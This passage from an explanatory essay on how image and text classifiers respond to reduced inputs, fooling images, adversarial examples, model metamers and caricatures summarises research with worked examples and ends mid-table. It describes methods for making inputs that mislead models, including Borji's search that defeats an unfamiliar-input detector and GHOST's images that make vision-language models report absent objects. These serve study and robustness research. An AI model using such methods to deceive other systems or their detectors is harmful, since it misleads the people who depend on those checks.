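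Adding crops to the training data reduced the number of fragile crops but left many. Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the network was just sensitive to an object's position. They made a version that pooled its features over the whole image, so its answers barely changed when an object moved on a black background. This version still had almost as many fragile crops. Moving a crop changes the object's position within it, but also adds and removes parts of the image at the edges.

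### Backward selection on six regions

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for minimal sets of individual pixels. Let $f(x)$ be the network's confidence in the label it gives to image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same image with every pixel outside the set $S$ replaced by an average value. A sufficient input subset is a minimal $S$ for which

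$$f(x_S) \geq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. There are too many subsets to try them all, so Carter and colleagues used backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and note the network's confidence without it.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and keep a record of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

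As an invented example, a network divides a photograph of a cow into six regions. Each visible region contributes points: 4 for the grass, 3 for the cow's head, 2 for its body, 1 for its legs, 1 for a fence and 0 for the sky. With a total of $t$ points, the network's confidence in "cow" is $1/(1+e^{-(t-3)})$. The threshold is 90%, which requires at least 5.2 points.

| Region masked | Points left | Confidence |
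|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 99.97% |
| Sky | 11 | 99.97% |
| Legs | 10 | 99.9% |
| Fence | 9 | 99.8% |
| Body | 7 | 98.2% |
| Head | 4 | 73.1% |
| Grass | 0 | 4.7% |

Restoring the grass brings the confidence to 73.1%, and restoring the head as well brings it to 98.2%. The algorithm therefore returns the grass and the head. Four other subsets are also minimal, each with 6 points and a confidence of 95.3%: grass and body; grass, legs and fence; head, body and legs; and head, body and fence. No region appears in all five, so none is necessary. Masking only the grass in the full picture would lower the confidence by less than two percentage points.

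The legs and the fence were tied, so the algorithm had to pick one to mask first. The choice can affect real results. For one of Carter and colleagues' networks, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the images, but they moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random.

### Confident answers from scattered pixels

Carter and colleagues applied backward selection to three CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On average, 2% to 3% of an image's pixels were enough for 99% confidence. When they kept 5% of the pixels, about 50 in each image, a ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of the images correctly, compared with 95.2% for full images. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, it did no better than guessing.

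Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Four people looked at selected pixels from 100 images. They identified 19.2% of the images from 5% of the pixels, 40.0% from 30% and 68.2% from 50%.

Carter and colleagues found similar subsets in larger photographs from ImageNet. The pixels that sufficed for "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. Backward selection would have required about four billion runs of the network per photograph, so they used a faster approximation that masks 100 pixels at a time. The selected pixels clustered near the borders, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the faster method also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original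 method did not, so some of the clustering may come from the search method. Other subsets of pixels might also have sufficed.

### Deleting words from a question

The same approach works on text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the network's answer stayed the same. They measured the importance of word $x_i$ by how much the confidence in answer $y$ fell without it,

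$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

and estimated this from the network's gradients to save time.

Feng and colleagues shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". A network answering from a paragraph of text still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another network, asked about the colour of a flower in a picture, still answered "yellow" when the question was just "flower?" On average, the questions in both tasks could be cut to 2.3 words without changing the answer.

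People did much worse on the shortened questions. Their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on questions about paragraphs, and their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on questions about pictures. However, the paragraph or picture stayed complete and may have supplied most of the evidence for the answer, so the word "did" by itself is not a minimal stimulus for "Colorado Springs experiments".

In one example, the paragraph named two American football teams and the question was where the Broncos practised. The network treated "Broncos" as the least important word, so the algorithm deleted it first. Without it, a person could not tell which team the question was about, but the network's confidence stayed at about 0.9 for several more deletions.

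### Whether unfamiliar inputs are a fair test

Neither a photograph with 95% of its pixels masked nor a one-word question resembles anything in the training data. Training doesn't determine how a network answers on such inputs, just as it doesn't for cows on beaches, so the network may be confident about them without using the same evidence on ordinary inputs. Feng and colleagues largely accept this explanation, and attribute their results to networks never having learned to lower their confidence on nonsense. The search adds to the problem because it tries many unfamiliar inputs and keeps those on which confidence stays high.

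One reply is to train new networks on the reduced inputs. If a network can learn to classify unseen images from the selected pixels, those pixels must contain real information about the classes. Carter and colleagues did this with every combination of three network designs. The table shows the percentage of test images labelled correctly.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20, 5% of pixels | New ResNet18, 5% of pixels | New VGG16, 5% of pixels |
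|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels are valid signals whatever the network's design. But the new networks' accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels. A ResNet20 scores 92.5% when trained on full images and 94.9% with only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. The full images contained all of those pixels, so the improvement must come from the selection. ResNet18 picked pixels that supported its own answer, and its choice probably reveals that answer to the new network. Training a network on the positions of the selected pixels, without their colours, would test this directly.

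Randomly chosen pixels cannot reveal the answer in this way. New networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels were right on 50% to 54% of images, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a network trained on a random 10% of pixels scored 64.5%, and one trained on selected pixels scored 71.4%. Sparse pixels therefore contain information, but random ones are spread over the whole picture, including the object, so these results do not show that networks use meaningless cues.

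Even a fully successful retraining would show only that the information is available, not that the original network uses it on ordinary photographs. The new ResNet18 networks classified only 21% of full images correctly, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may rely on different features from the original.

Testing a reduced input on other networks is another way to answer the objection. The input should also work on them if it relies on a shortcut in the data they were all trained on, but not if it relies on a quirk of one network. Another ResNet18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of the first one's selected pixel sets correctly, which favours a quirk. Feng and colleagues obtained the opposite result in a task where the network classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. A network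 with a different design gave the same answer to 81.3% of the shortened sentences. That task has a known shortcut, since a network can learn to answer from the second sentence alone.

Training can also make reduced inputs familiar. Feng and colleagues trained their networks further to be uncertain about shortened inputs while remaining accurate on full ones. They maximised

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big),$$

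where $\tilde{x}$ is a shortened input, $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The average minimal question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and "did" became "spend Astor money on?" People's score on the minimal questions rose from 32 to 52. The network's accuracy on full questions hardly changed (77.4% before and 78.0% after). Its ordinary performance was therefore compatible with very different minimal questions, which supports the objection.

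The networks' mistakes are the best evidence that minimal subsets are relevant to ordinary images. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold. Lower confidence cannot explain this, because a less confident network should need more pixels to reach the threshold. When they trained and tested networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing, the minimal subsets grew. ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point.

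### Reduced inputs for newer models

Newer language models also tolerate heavy deletion. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts that contained several worked examples of a task, without changing the content of the model's output. The figure was about 80% to 86% for the two largest models and 44% to 52% for two smaller ones. This is less troubling than a question reduced to "did", because a prompt with several examples repeats a lot that a person could skip too.

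*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) deletes words from questions according to their part of speech, at increasingly strict levels. It doesn't use the model's confidence to choose the words, so it avoids searching for inputs that happen to suit the model.

For models that take several images at once, *ASTERISM* (2026) measures how far a single image is sufficient. If $A_{\text{text}}$, $A_{\text{one}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are a model's accuracies with no images, one image and all of them, the recovery ratio is

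$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{one}} - A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{text}}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that one image gives nearly all the benefit. On questions that an earlier check had rejected as too easy to answer from one image or from the text, the median ratio over 23 models was 0.78. On the questions that had passed, it was 0.18. Grey rectangles hid the other images, which raises the unfamiliar-input objection again. With images from other questions in place of the rectangles, the medians were 0.65 and 0.14, so the difference did not depend on the grey rectangles. Even on the questions that had passed, most of the models' wrong answers matched an answer they gave from one image alone.

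Models can sometimes answer from the text alone, as they did in the no-image tests of *Mirage*. In *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions, commercial models scored 51.5% without the visual evidence, about twice the 25.9% expected from guessing. The paper attributes this to ordinary test-taking methods, such as eliminating implausible options. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points on others, so the result for one task is weak evidence about another.

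Tests of necessity are harder to interpret. *AIM-CoT* (2025) masked the 50 image regions with the highest attention weights in four models, and average scores fell by less than 1%. The models may have had backup cues elsewhere in the image, as the invented cow network did, or they may have answered from the text. The attention weights may also have been a poor guide to what the models used. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) instead uses an automatic detector to find the object that the question is about, then blurs it. On one of its three tests, the detector found nothing in about 19% of cases, many of them charts, and the method blurred the whole image.

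In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an essential part from a familiar object and asked ten models about it. The models tended to report the part as present, sometimes even when an external image-analysis tool indicated that it was missing. Some answers attributed the gap to another object hiding the part or to the part lying outside the frame.

Natural occlusion gives a less strange reduced input than scattered pixels, because partly hidden objects are common in ordinary photographs. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 models on 1,365 composite images in which one object covers part of another. The models became markedly worse at inferring the complete object as more of it was hidden.

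## Fooling images: confident labels on images people cannot read

A network can stay confident of its label when only a few scattered pixels of a photograph remain, too few for people to recognise the object. Researchers can also start from noise or a blank picture and change it until the network is confident of some label. If people can't recognise the labelled object in the result, it is a fooling image.

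A network might label a fooling image "lion" even though people see no lion in it. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a recognisable picture with changes that are too slight for people to notice but that change the network's label. For instance, the network might label an altered photograph of a lion "library".

### How to search for a fooling image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term and produced such images in two ways. One was an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's output:

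1. Start with a set of random images, and note which one gets the highest confidence for each label.
2. Pick one of these images and change it at random.
3. Show the new image to the network. If it beats the current best for any label, it takes that image's place.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

How the images look depends on how the program stores them. A direct encoding stores separate numbers for every pixel, and the program changes them independently, so the images look like television static. A pattern-generating encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One change to that network can affect the whole picture, which tends to produce symmetry, stripes and repeated shapes.

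The other method was activation maximisation by gradient ascent. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average training image with a little noise added. At each step, they calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's confidence $p_c$ in a chosen label $c$, then moved all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised it:

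$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x\, p_c(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. (The same rule can maximise the activity of a single internal unit, and a later section covers the pictures that result.)

Nguyen and colleagues also tried shrinking the image by 1% towards the average training image at every step. This produced pictures with more recognisable features, and the average confidence was still 98.6%. The network therefore gives the same label to both more and less readable images, and the search method influences which kind a researcher finds.

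### The results of 2014

Nguyen and colleagues tested LeNet, a CNN trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, and AlexNet, a CNN trained to recognize 1,000 categories using 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results of the evolutionary search.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Pattern-generating | 200 | 99.99% |
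| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Pattern-generating | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on photographs it labelled correctly, about the same as on the evolved patterns. Images that looked like static generally received lower confidence, but still reached at least 99% for 45 categories. Images made by gradient ascent reached 99.99%.

The patterns shared some features with the objects the network reported. The image labeled "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one labeled "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects.

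The researchers had hoped their search would produce recognisable images. People on the website Picbreeder had used the same pattern-generating encoding to breed pictures of recognisable things, and AlexNet's labels for these pictures often matched the names the breeders gave them. The encoding could therefore produce pictures that both people and networks recognise, but a search guided only by AlexNet's confidence usually didn't find them.

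Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether images evolved to fool one network would fool another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved for either one. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label to about 19%. Some fooling images evidently rely on features that several networks learn, and many others on features specific to one network.

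Retraining the digit network with fooling images as a separate class did not stop the search from finding new ones. After 14 rounds, the network's median confidence on the new images was still 99.15%. For AlexNet, one round lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the "fooling" class. It had learned to detect the pattern generator's style, so the drop is weak evidence that it had learned more about what a starfish looks like.

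### What 99.99% confidence measures

These networks compute their confidence from a list of scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, one per label, using the softmax formula:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The network's confidence in a label depends only on the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. With 1,000 labels, a label whose score exceeds each of the others by 16.1 gets a confidence of 99.99%. An image can therefore get a confident label without resembling any training photograph, as long as one label scores far above the rest.

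Nguyen and colleagues give a similar explanation. A classifier estimates $P(Y=y \mid X=x)$, the probability of a label given an image, and not $P(X=x)$, the probability of the image itself. The set of images it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the set that resembles its training examples, and it can be highly confident about images unlike any of those examples. They suggest that a model that also estimated $P(X=x)$ might be less confident about improbable images.

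### Newer networks

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reports results that bear on this suggestion. An ordinary adversarial attack changes an image $x$ into $x'$ so that the distance between them stays below a limit and the label changes. Borji reversed both conditions:

$$D(x, x') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y,$$

where $D$ is the distance, $\varepsilon$ is now a minimum and $y$ is the correct label. Each step moves the image in the direction that keeps the network confident of $y$, then pushes it back out if it has come too close to the original.

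A ResNet-18 network kept the correct label for every altered version of small photographs from CIFAR-10, with about 100% confidence. In a pilot study with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on the originals to 8% on the most altered versions, where people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The study collected only 12 judgements of the most altered versions, but the drop in accuracy is too large for the small sample to matter much. A small vision transformer and a network trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples also kept their labels.

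Borji also tested whether software could flag these images as unfamiliar. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none. A detector that measured how far the network's internal activity was from its activity on ordinary images flagged all. Borji then added this distance to the search as a small penalty, and detection fell from 100% to 0% while the network kept its labels. A check for unfamiliar inputs may therefore fail once a search takes it into account.

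Models that combine images and text have the same weakness. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) presents single images that CLIP scored as a good match for many different captions, although people found them unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions. Images optimised for a small number of captions also scored highly for many related ones.

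In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) searched for natural-looking pictures that make a vision-language model report an object that is not there. People can recognise what the pictures show, so the pictures are not fooling images in the strict sense. The method adjusts a numerical summary of a photograph until the model is likely to answer "yes" to a question such as "Do you see a knife in the image?" It also keeps the summary close to the original and away from descriptions of a knife. An image generator then draws a picture from the summary, and the program discards the picture if an object detector finds a knife in it. In one result, the stem of a banana resembles the edge of a blade.

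The method worked on 28% to 32% of photographs for three models, and in 89% of responses, people agreed that the object was absent. Pictures made for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, also misled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time, which suggests that models share some of these false cues. By contrast, the ImageNet photographs that Borji altered for ResNet-152 transferred poorly to another CNN, which kept the label for only 10% at a moderate distance and for none at the largest.

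### From a confident label to a missing concept

People often take fooling images as proof that a network has not learned what its makers intended. The argument runs as follows:

1. The network confidently labels an image "starfish".
2. People do not recognise a starfish in it.
3. A viewer that had learned the intended concept would not label an image "starfish" if people see no starfish in it.
4. Therefore the network has not learned the intended concept.

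A fooling image shows only that the network's rule for labeling images differs from the human one somewhere. The two rules could still agree on nearly every photograph, so one odd image cannot support the much stronger claim that the network has no concept of a starfish.

The label "starfish" may also not mean the same thing for the network as for people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as they do with illusory faces. A classifier with 1,000 labels and no "none of these" option can't express this difference, so its answer may mean only that the image is more like a starfish than like anything else on the list. By that standard, the label might be reasonable.

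This defence doesn't apply to the vision-language models in *GHOST*, which could have answered "no" when asked whether they saw a knife. Their errors are therefore better evidence of a mismatch than AlexNet's "starfish" label.

### Whether people can read the images after all

Zhou and Firestone also questioned the claim that people cannot recognise fooling images. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess its labels. Four of their eight experiments used 48 of the evolved patterns from Nguyen and colleagues, and a fifth used eight of the images that look like television static. About 200 people took part in each of these five experiments.

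Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often the average participant agreed with it.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
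| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Name the picture, using the same 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 labels, nearly 90% of participants beat chance, but none of the 335 people in the two experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures. Chance is one match in 48, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would score. A person who guesses at random makes no matches with probability $(47/48)^{48} = 0.364$ and exactly one with probability 0.372, which leaves 0.264 for two or more. The method would therefore report that

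$$0.264 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.372) = 45\%$$

of blindfolded people agreed with the machine. The observed 88% and 90% are well above this, so the agreement is real, but it is small.

Forced choice can also make a little information look like recognition. Suppose a person sees only an orange blob, and 24 of the 48 labels, including the machine's, name things that are often orange. If the alternative is a random label, the person can rule it out about half the time and must guess otherwise, so they would agree with the machine about 75% of the time. Zhou and Firestone found almost exactly this rate with two labels. The same person would agree only 4% of the time when choosing from all 48. Participants did better than that partly because a few pictures, such as one of a chain-link fence, plainly show what the label names. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

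Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the alternatives people could choose from. For example, AlexNet had labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices. Across ten such pictures, people chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected by chance. AlexNet had been more than 99% confident in its labels with all 999 others available. The researchers picked the new alternatives to be confusing, but nobody looking at a photograph of a volcano would choose "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp".

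Agreement depended on the choice of images too. When Dujmović and colleagues used the evolved images that people had judged least like their category, agreement fell below chance, though the network's confidence was just as high. They also used gradients to turn random static into images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled with over 99% confidence. People matched these images to labels no better than chance, both overall and for every individual image.

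In another experiment, they used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When people chose among competing labels, they picked that label slightly less often than chance. But one of the researchers had first removed any images that resembled their category, which would have lowered the agreement between people and networks. The result shows that networks can share a response that people lack, but not how common this is.

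People do not recognise most fooling images. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants spontaneously recognised the objects. But their experiments show that many evolved patterns share colours and simple shapes with the category the network assigned them, which makes the network's answers less bizarre than they first seem.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network may respond to something in an image that people can't see but that is still useful evidence. In the main experiment, as described in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on only these images, with the wrong labels. The new network might, for example, learn "bicycle" from pictures that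 people see as birds. It nevertheless did well on unaltered photographs.

To a person, the training labels in this example look wrong. Only the faint pattern that the alteration added to the pictures could teach the new network to label real bicycles correctly, so that pattern must also occur in real photographs of bicycles. Carter and colleagues' retraining on selected pixels was less conclusive, because the selection could have revealed the first network's answer and the new networks did badly on full images. Here the test photographs were unaltered, so they could not reveal the first network's answer.

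An invented example shows how a pattern can be both invisible and informative. Take grey pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and suppose that the brightness of each pixel varies with standard deviation $s$. In bicycle pictures, a fixed half of the pixels are on average $0.01s$ brighter than usual and the other half $0.01s$ darker. In bird pictures, the shifts are reversed. Nobody would notice this in a single picture. But a network can add up the first half and subtract the second. If the pixels vary independently, the averages of this sum for bicycles and birds differ by $0.02s \times 50{,}176$, and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{50{,}176} = 224s$. The sensitivity is

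$$d' = \frac{0.02 \times 50{,}176}{224} = 4.5,$$

which allows 98.7% accuracy. Shifting each pixel of a bicycle picture by only $0.02s$ makes the sum typical of a bird. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the numbers only illustrate the principle.)

If a fooling image contains such patterns, the network has correctly learned something about its data, although its concept still differs from the intended one, which depends on human judgement. The network may still be right about which patterns go with which labels, and more training photographs of the same kind would not necessarily remove the difference.

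Some mismatches are probably plain errors, though. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place in most directions, so it misclassified some points on each sphere. No hidden pattern justified those errors, which came from a slightly wrong rule that random tests almost never exposed.

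### Images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph

A fooling image shares only a label with real photographs of its category. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked for a closer match. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a viewer cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activity as a given photograph at some stage of a network. To make one, Feather and colleagues started from noise and used gradients to minimise

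$$\frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert},$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the activity that the photograph $x$ produces at stage $l$, and $f_l(x')$ is the activity that the new image produces there. Every later stage receives its input from stage $l$, so it must also treat the two images almost identically. This removes the worry that the network was merely forced to pick the closest label. The method also works on networks that have no labels.

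If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore when they name objects, people should be able to name the object in the metamer. Groups of about 20 people sorted metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early stages, which looked much like the photographs. Their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) on metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks. Many of these images looked like noise, though the networks labelled them as reliably as the photographs. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

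In adversarial training, images are altered to mislead the network, which then learns to label them correctly. People recognised metamers more often when the network had been trained this way, but still less often than photographs. The benefit doesn't seem to come from resistance to adversarial examples itself, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

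*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs to mislead adversarially trained networks. The alterations also changed what people reported seeing, even though they were less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. When a network learns features closer to human ones, an image that fools it may also fool people.

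People might also have metamers that other viewers would find meaningless. Nobody can check this directly, because constructing them would require detailed access to a person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design made the networks' metamers more recognisable, so a recognition system need not have unrecognisable metamers to the same degree. They also warn against reading too much into a pass, because a system that merely copied its input would pass perfectly. Its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

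When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks usually could not either, which suggests that each network ignores differences that affect the others. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) therefore matched one image to several networks in turn. With a group of four CNNs, even the late-stage metamers looked recognisable, and other networks often labelled them correctly. Groups of standard vision transformers did not show this benefit.

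Lukas and colleagues used other networks instead of people as judges. Feather and colleagues' results support this substitution, because recognition by people and by other networks was strongly correlated. However, results can depend heavily on which network is used. For the most heavily altered ImageNet photographs in Borji's study, a second CNN recognised none, while CLIP recognised a third.

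## Caricature and the image a model rates as most face-like

The search for a fooling image changes the image in whichever direction raises a network's confidence, and often produces something people can't interpret. A caricaturist also exaggerates, but chooses to exaggerate how a face differs from the average. A long nose becomes longer and close-set eyes move closer together, yet people usually still recognise the person. Exaggeration can therefore preserve a concept or destroy it, which matters if anyone plans to use a learned concept as a target and push towards its extreme.

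### Exaggeration in face space

Psychologists often treat a face as a point in a "face space", where each dimension is a measurement and similar faces lie close together. If $\bar f$ is the average face and $f$ is a particular face, the formula

$$f_k = \bar f + k\,(f - \bar f)$$

gives a caricature when $k$ is above 1 and the original face when $k$ is 1. Values between 0 and 1 give an anti-caricature, which is closer to the average than the original.

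Suppose the average nose is 50 mm long and the average distance between the pupils is 62 mm. Anna's measurements are 54 and 60, a difference of $(+4, -2)$ from the average, so her caricature at $k = 1.5$ has a nose of 56 mm and pupils 59 mm apart. Ben's measurements are 51 and 66, which puts him 6.7 mm from Anna in this two-measurement space. Caricaturing both faces at $k = 1.5$ increases that distance to 10.1 mm, because the formula multiplies every distance between faces by $k$. If a change in lighting or viewpoint then shifts the measurements by a few millimetres, the two faces are less likely to be confused.

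Caricaturing seems to help people recognise faces. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* reviews studies in which caricaturing improved recognition of line drawings and photographs, while anti-caricaturing made people slower and less accurate. People who learn new faces from caricatures are also better at recognising the undistorted faces later. *Caricaturing faces to improve identity recognition in low vision simulations* describes caricaturing as an effective way to enhance images for people whose sight is too poor to tell faces apart.

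The benefit has limits. Extreme caricatures activate parts of the brain that respond selectively to objects, as the title of the fMRI study states, so the brain may no longer process a sufficiently exaggerated face simply as a face. People also don't like caricatures more for being easier to recognise. *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* (Anderson and Livingstone, 2024) tested whether caricatures appeal to people because they stimulate the brain more strongly than the real faces do. The more a celebrity's photograph was caricatured, the less appealing people found it, whether or not they knew the celebrity well.

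### Peak shift

Learning to tell two things apart can create a preference for exaggeration. Suppose an animal gets food for responding to one stimulus, $a$, and nothing for responding to a similar one, $b$. It will often then respond most strongly to a stimulus beyond $a$, on the side away from $b$. Psychologists call this peak shift.

A standard explanation is that the reward creates a tendency to respond around $a$, and the lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back around $b$. With bell-shaped curves for both, the response to stimulus $x$ is

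$$R(x) = e^{-(x-a)^2/2} - c\,e^{-(x-b)^2/2},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the tendency to hold back. At $x = a$, the first curve is at its peak and therefore flat, but the second is still falling as $x$ moves away from $b$. Subtracting less and less makes the total rise, so the peak must lie beyond $a$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, it lies at about 1.29. (The gull chicks that pecked hardest at a red rod had only just hatched, so training of this kind cannot explain their response.)

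A classifier is also trained to tell things apart, so it may well respond most strongly to inputs more extreme than its training examples. In the formula above, the response soon falls again as $x$ increases because both curves fade to zero, but a network's score doesn't have to fall.

### Caricatures in face-recognition networks

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, showed caricatures to two CNNs trained to identify people from ordinary photographs. The researchers used laser scans of 140 heads to make five versions of each face, with 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and 125% of its original difference from the average. They rendered each version from five viewpoints under two kinds of lighting, for a total of 7,000 images.

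These networks turn a face image into a list of a few hundred numbers. To test whether two images show the same person, researchers measure the angle between their lists. A smaller angle means a higher similarity. Hill and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of images of one person gets a higher similarity than a random pair showing two different people. Guessing would score 0.5. They paired different people only if they were of the same gender, which makes the test harder.

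| Identity strength | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Network B | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Accuracy rises with identity strength, but nearly all of the rise comes from the anti-caricatures. Both networks were almost perfect on the original faces, so caricatures could hardly improve accuracy. The similarity between images is more informative than accuracy. Caricaturing made different people less similar in Network A, while images of the same person stayed about as similar as before. The network also treated the caricature and the 75% version as nearly equivalent to the original face, but not the 50% and 25% versions.

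Hill and colleagues describe this as mimicking human perception, but a very simple system would behave in the same way. Suppose that the list for every face is the sum of a part shared by all faces and a part unique to the person, that these parts have equal length, and that all of them are at right angles to one another. If caricaturing multiplies the unique part by $k$, the similarity between two people (the cosine of the angle) is

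$$\frac{1}{1+k^2},$$

and the similarity between a person's altered and original faces is

$$\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{2(1+k^2)}}.$$

The similarity between two people's faces falls from 0.94 at 25% identity strength to 0.50 at 100% and 0.39 at 125%. A face's similarity to its own original is 0.86 at 25%, 0.95 at 50%, and 0.99 at both 75% and 125%. The pattern therefore follows from each face having a shared part and a unique part, whatever features the unique part contains.

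The experiment also can't identify those features, because the alterations exaggerated both the shape of each face and its surface colouring. A network that relied mostly on skin tone could have benefited too. *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently* used faces at 60%, 100% and 140% of identity strength and found that these changes in strength affected people and computational models differently.

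### A typical face, an exaggerated face and the highest score

Someone who asks a system for "the most face-like image" could mean a typical face, a face with exaggerated features, or the input that a classifier gives the highest possible face score. These can be very different images, even with the best possible classifier.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier measures a single property $x$ of each image. Among images without faces, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among faces, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is again 1. Faces and non-faces are equally common. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that an image shows a face, which is

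$$s(x) = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = 2x - 2.$$

Suppose also that $x$ cannot exceed 20.

| Request | $x$ | Score | Probability of "face" | Frequency among faces, relative to the typical face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical face | 2 | 2 | 88% | 1 |
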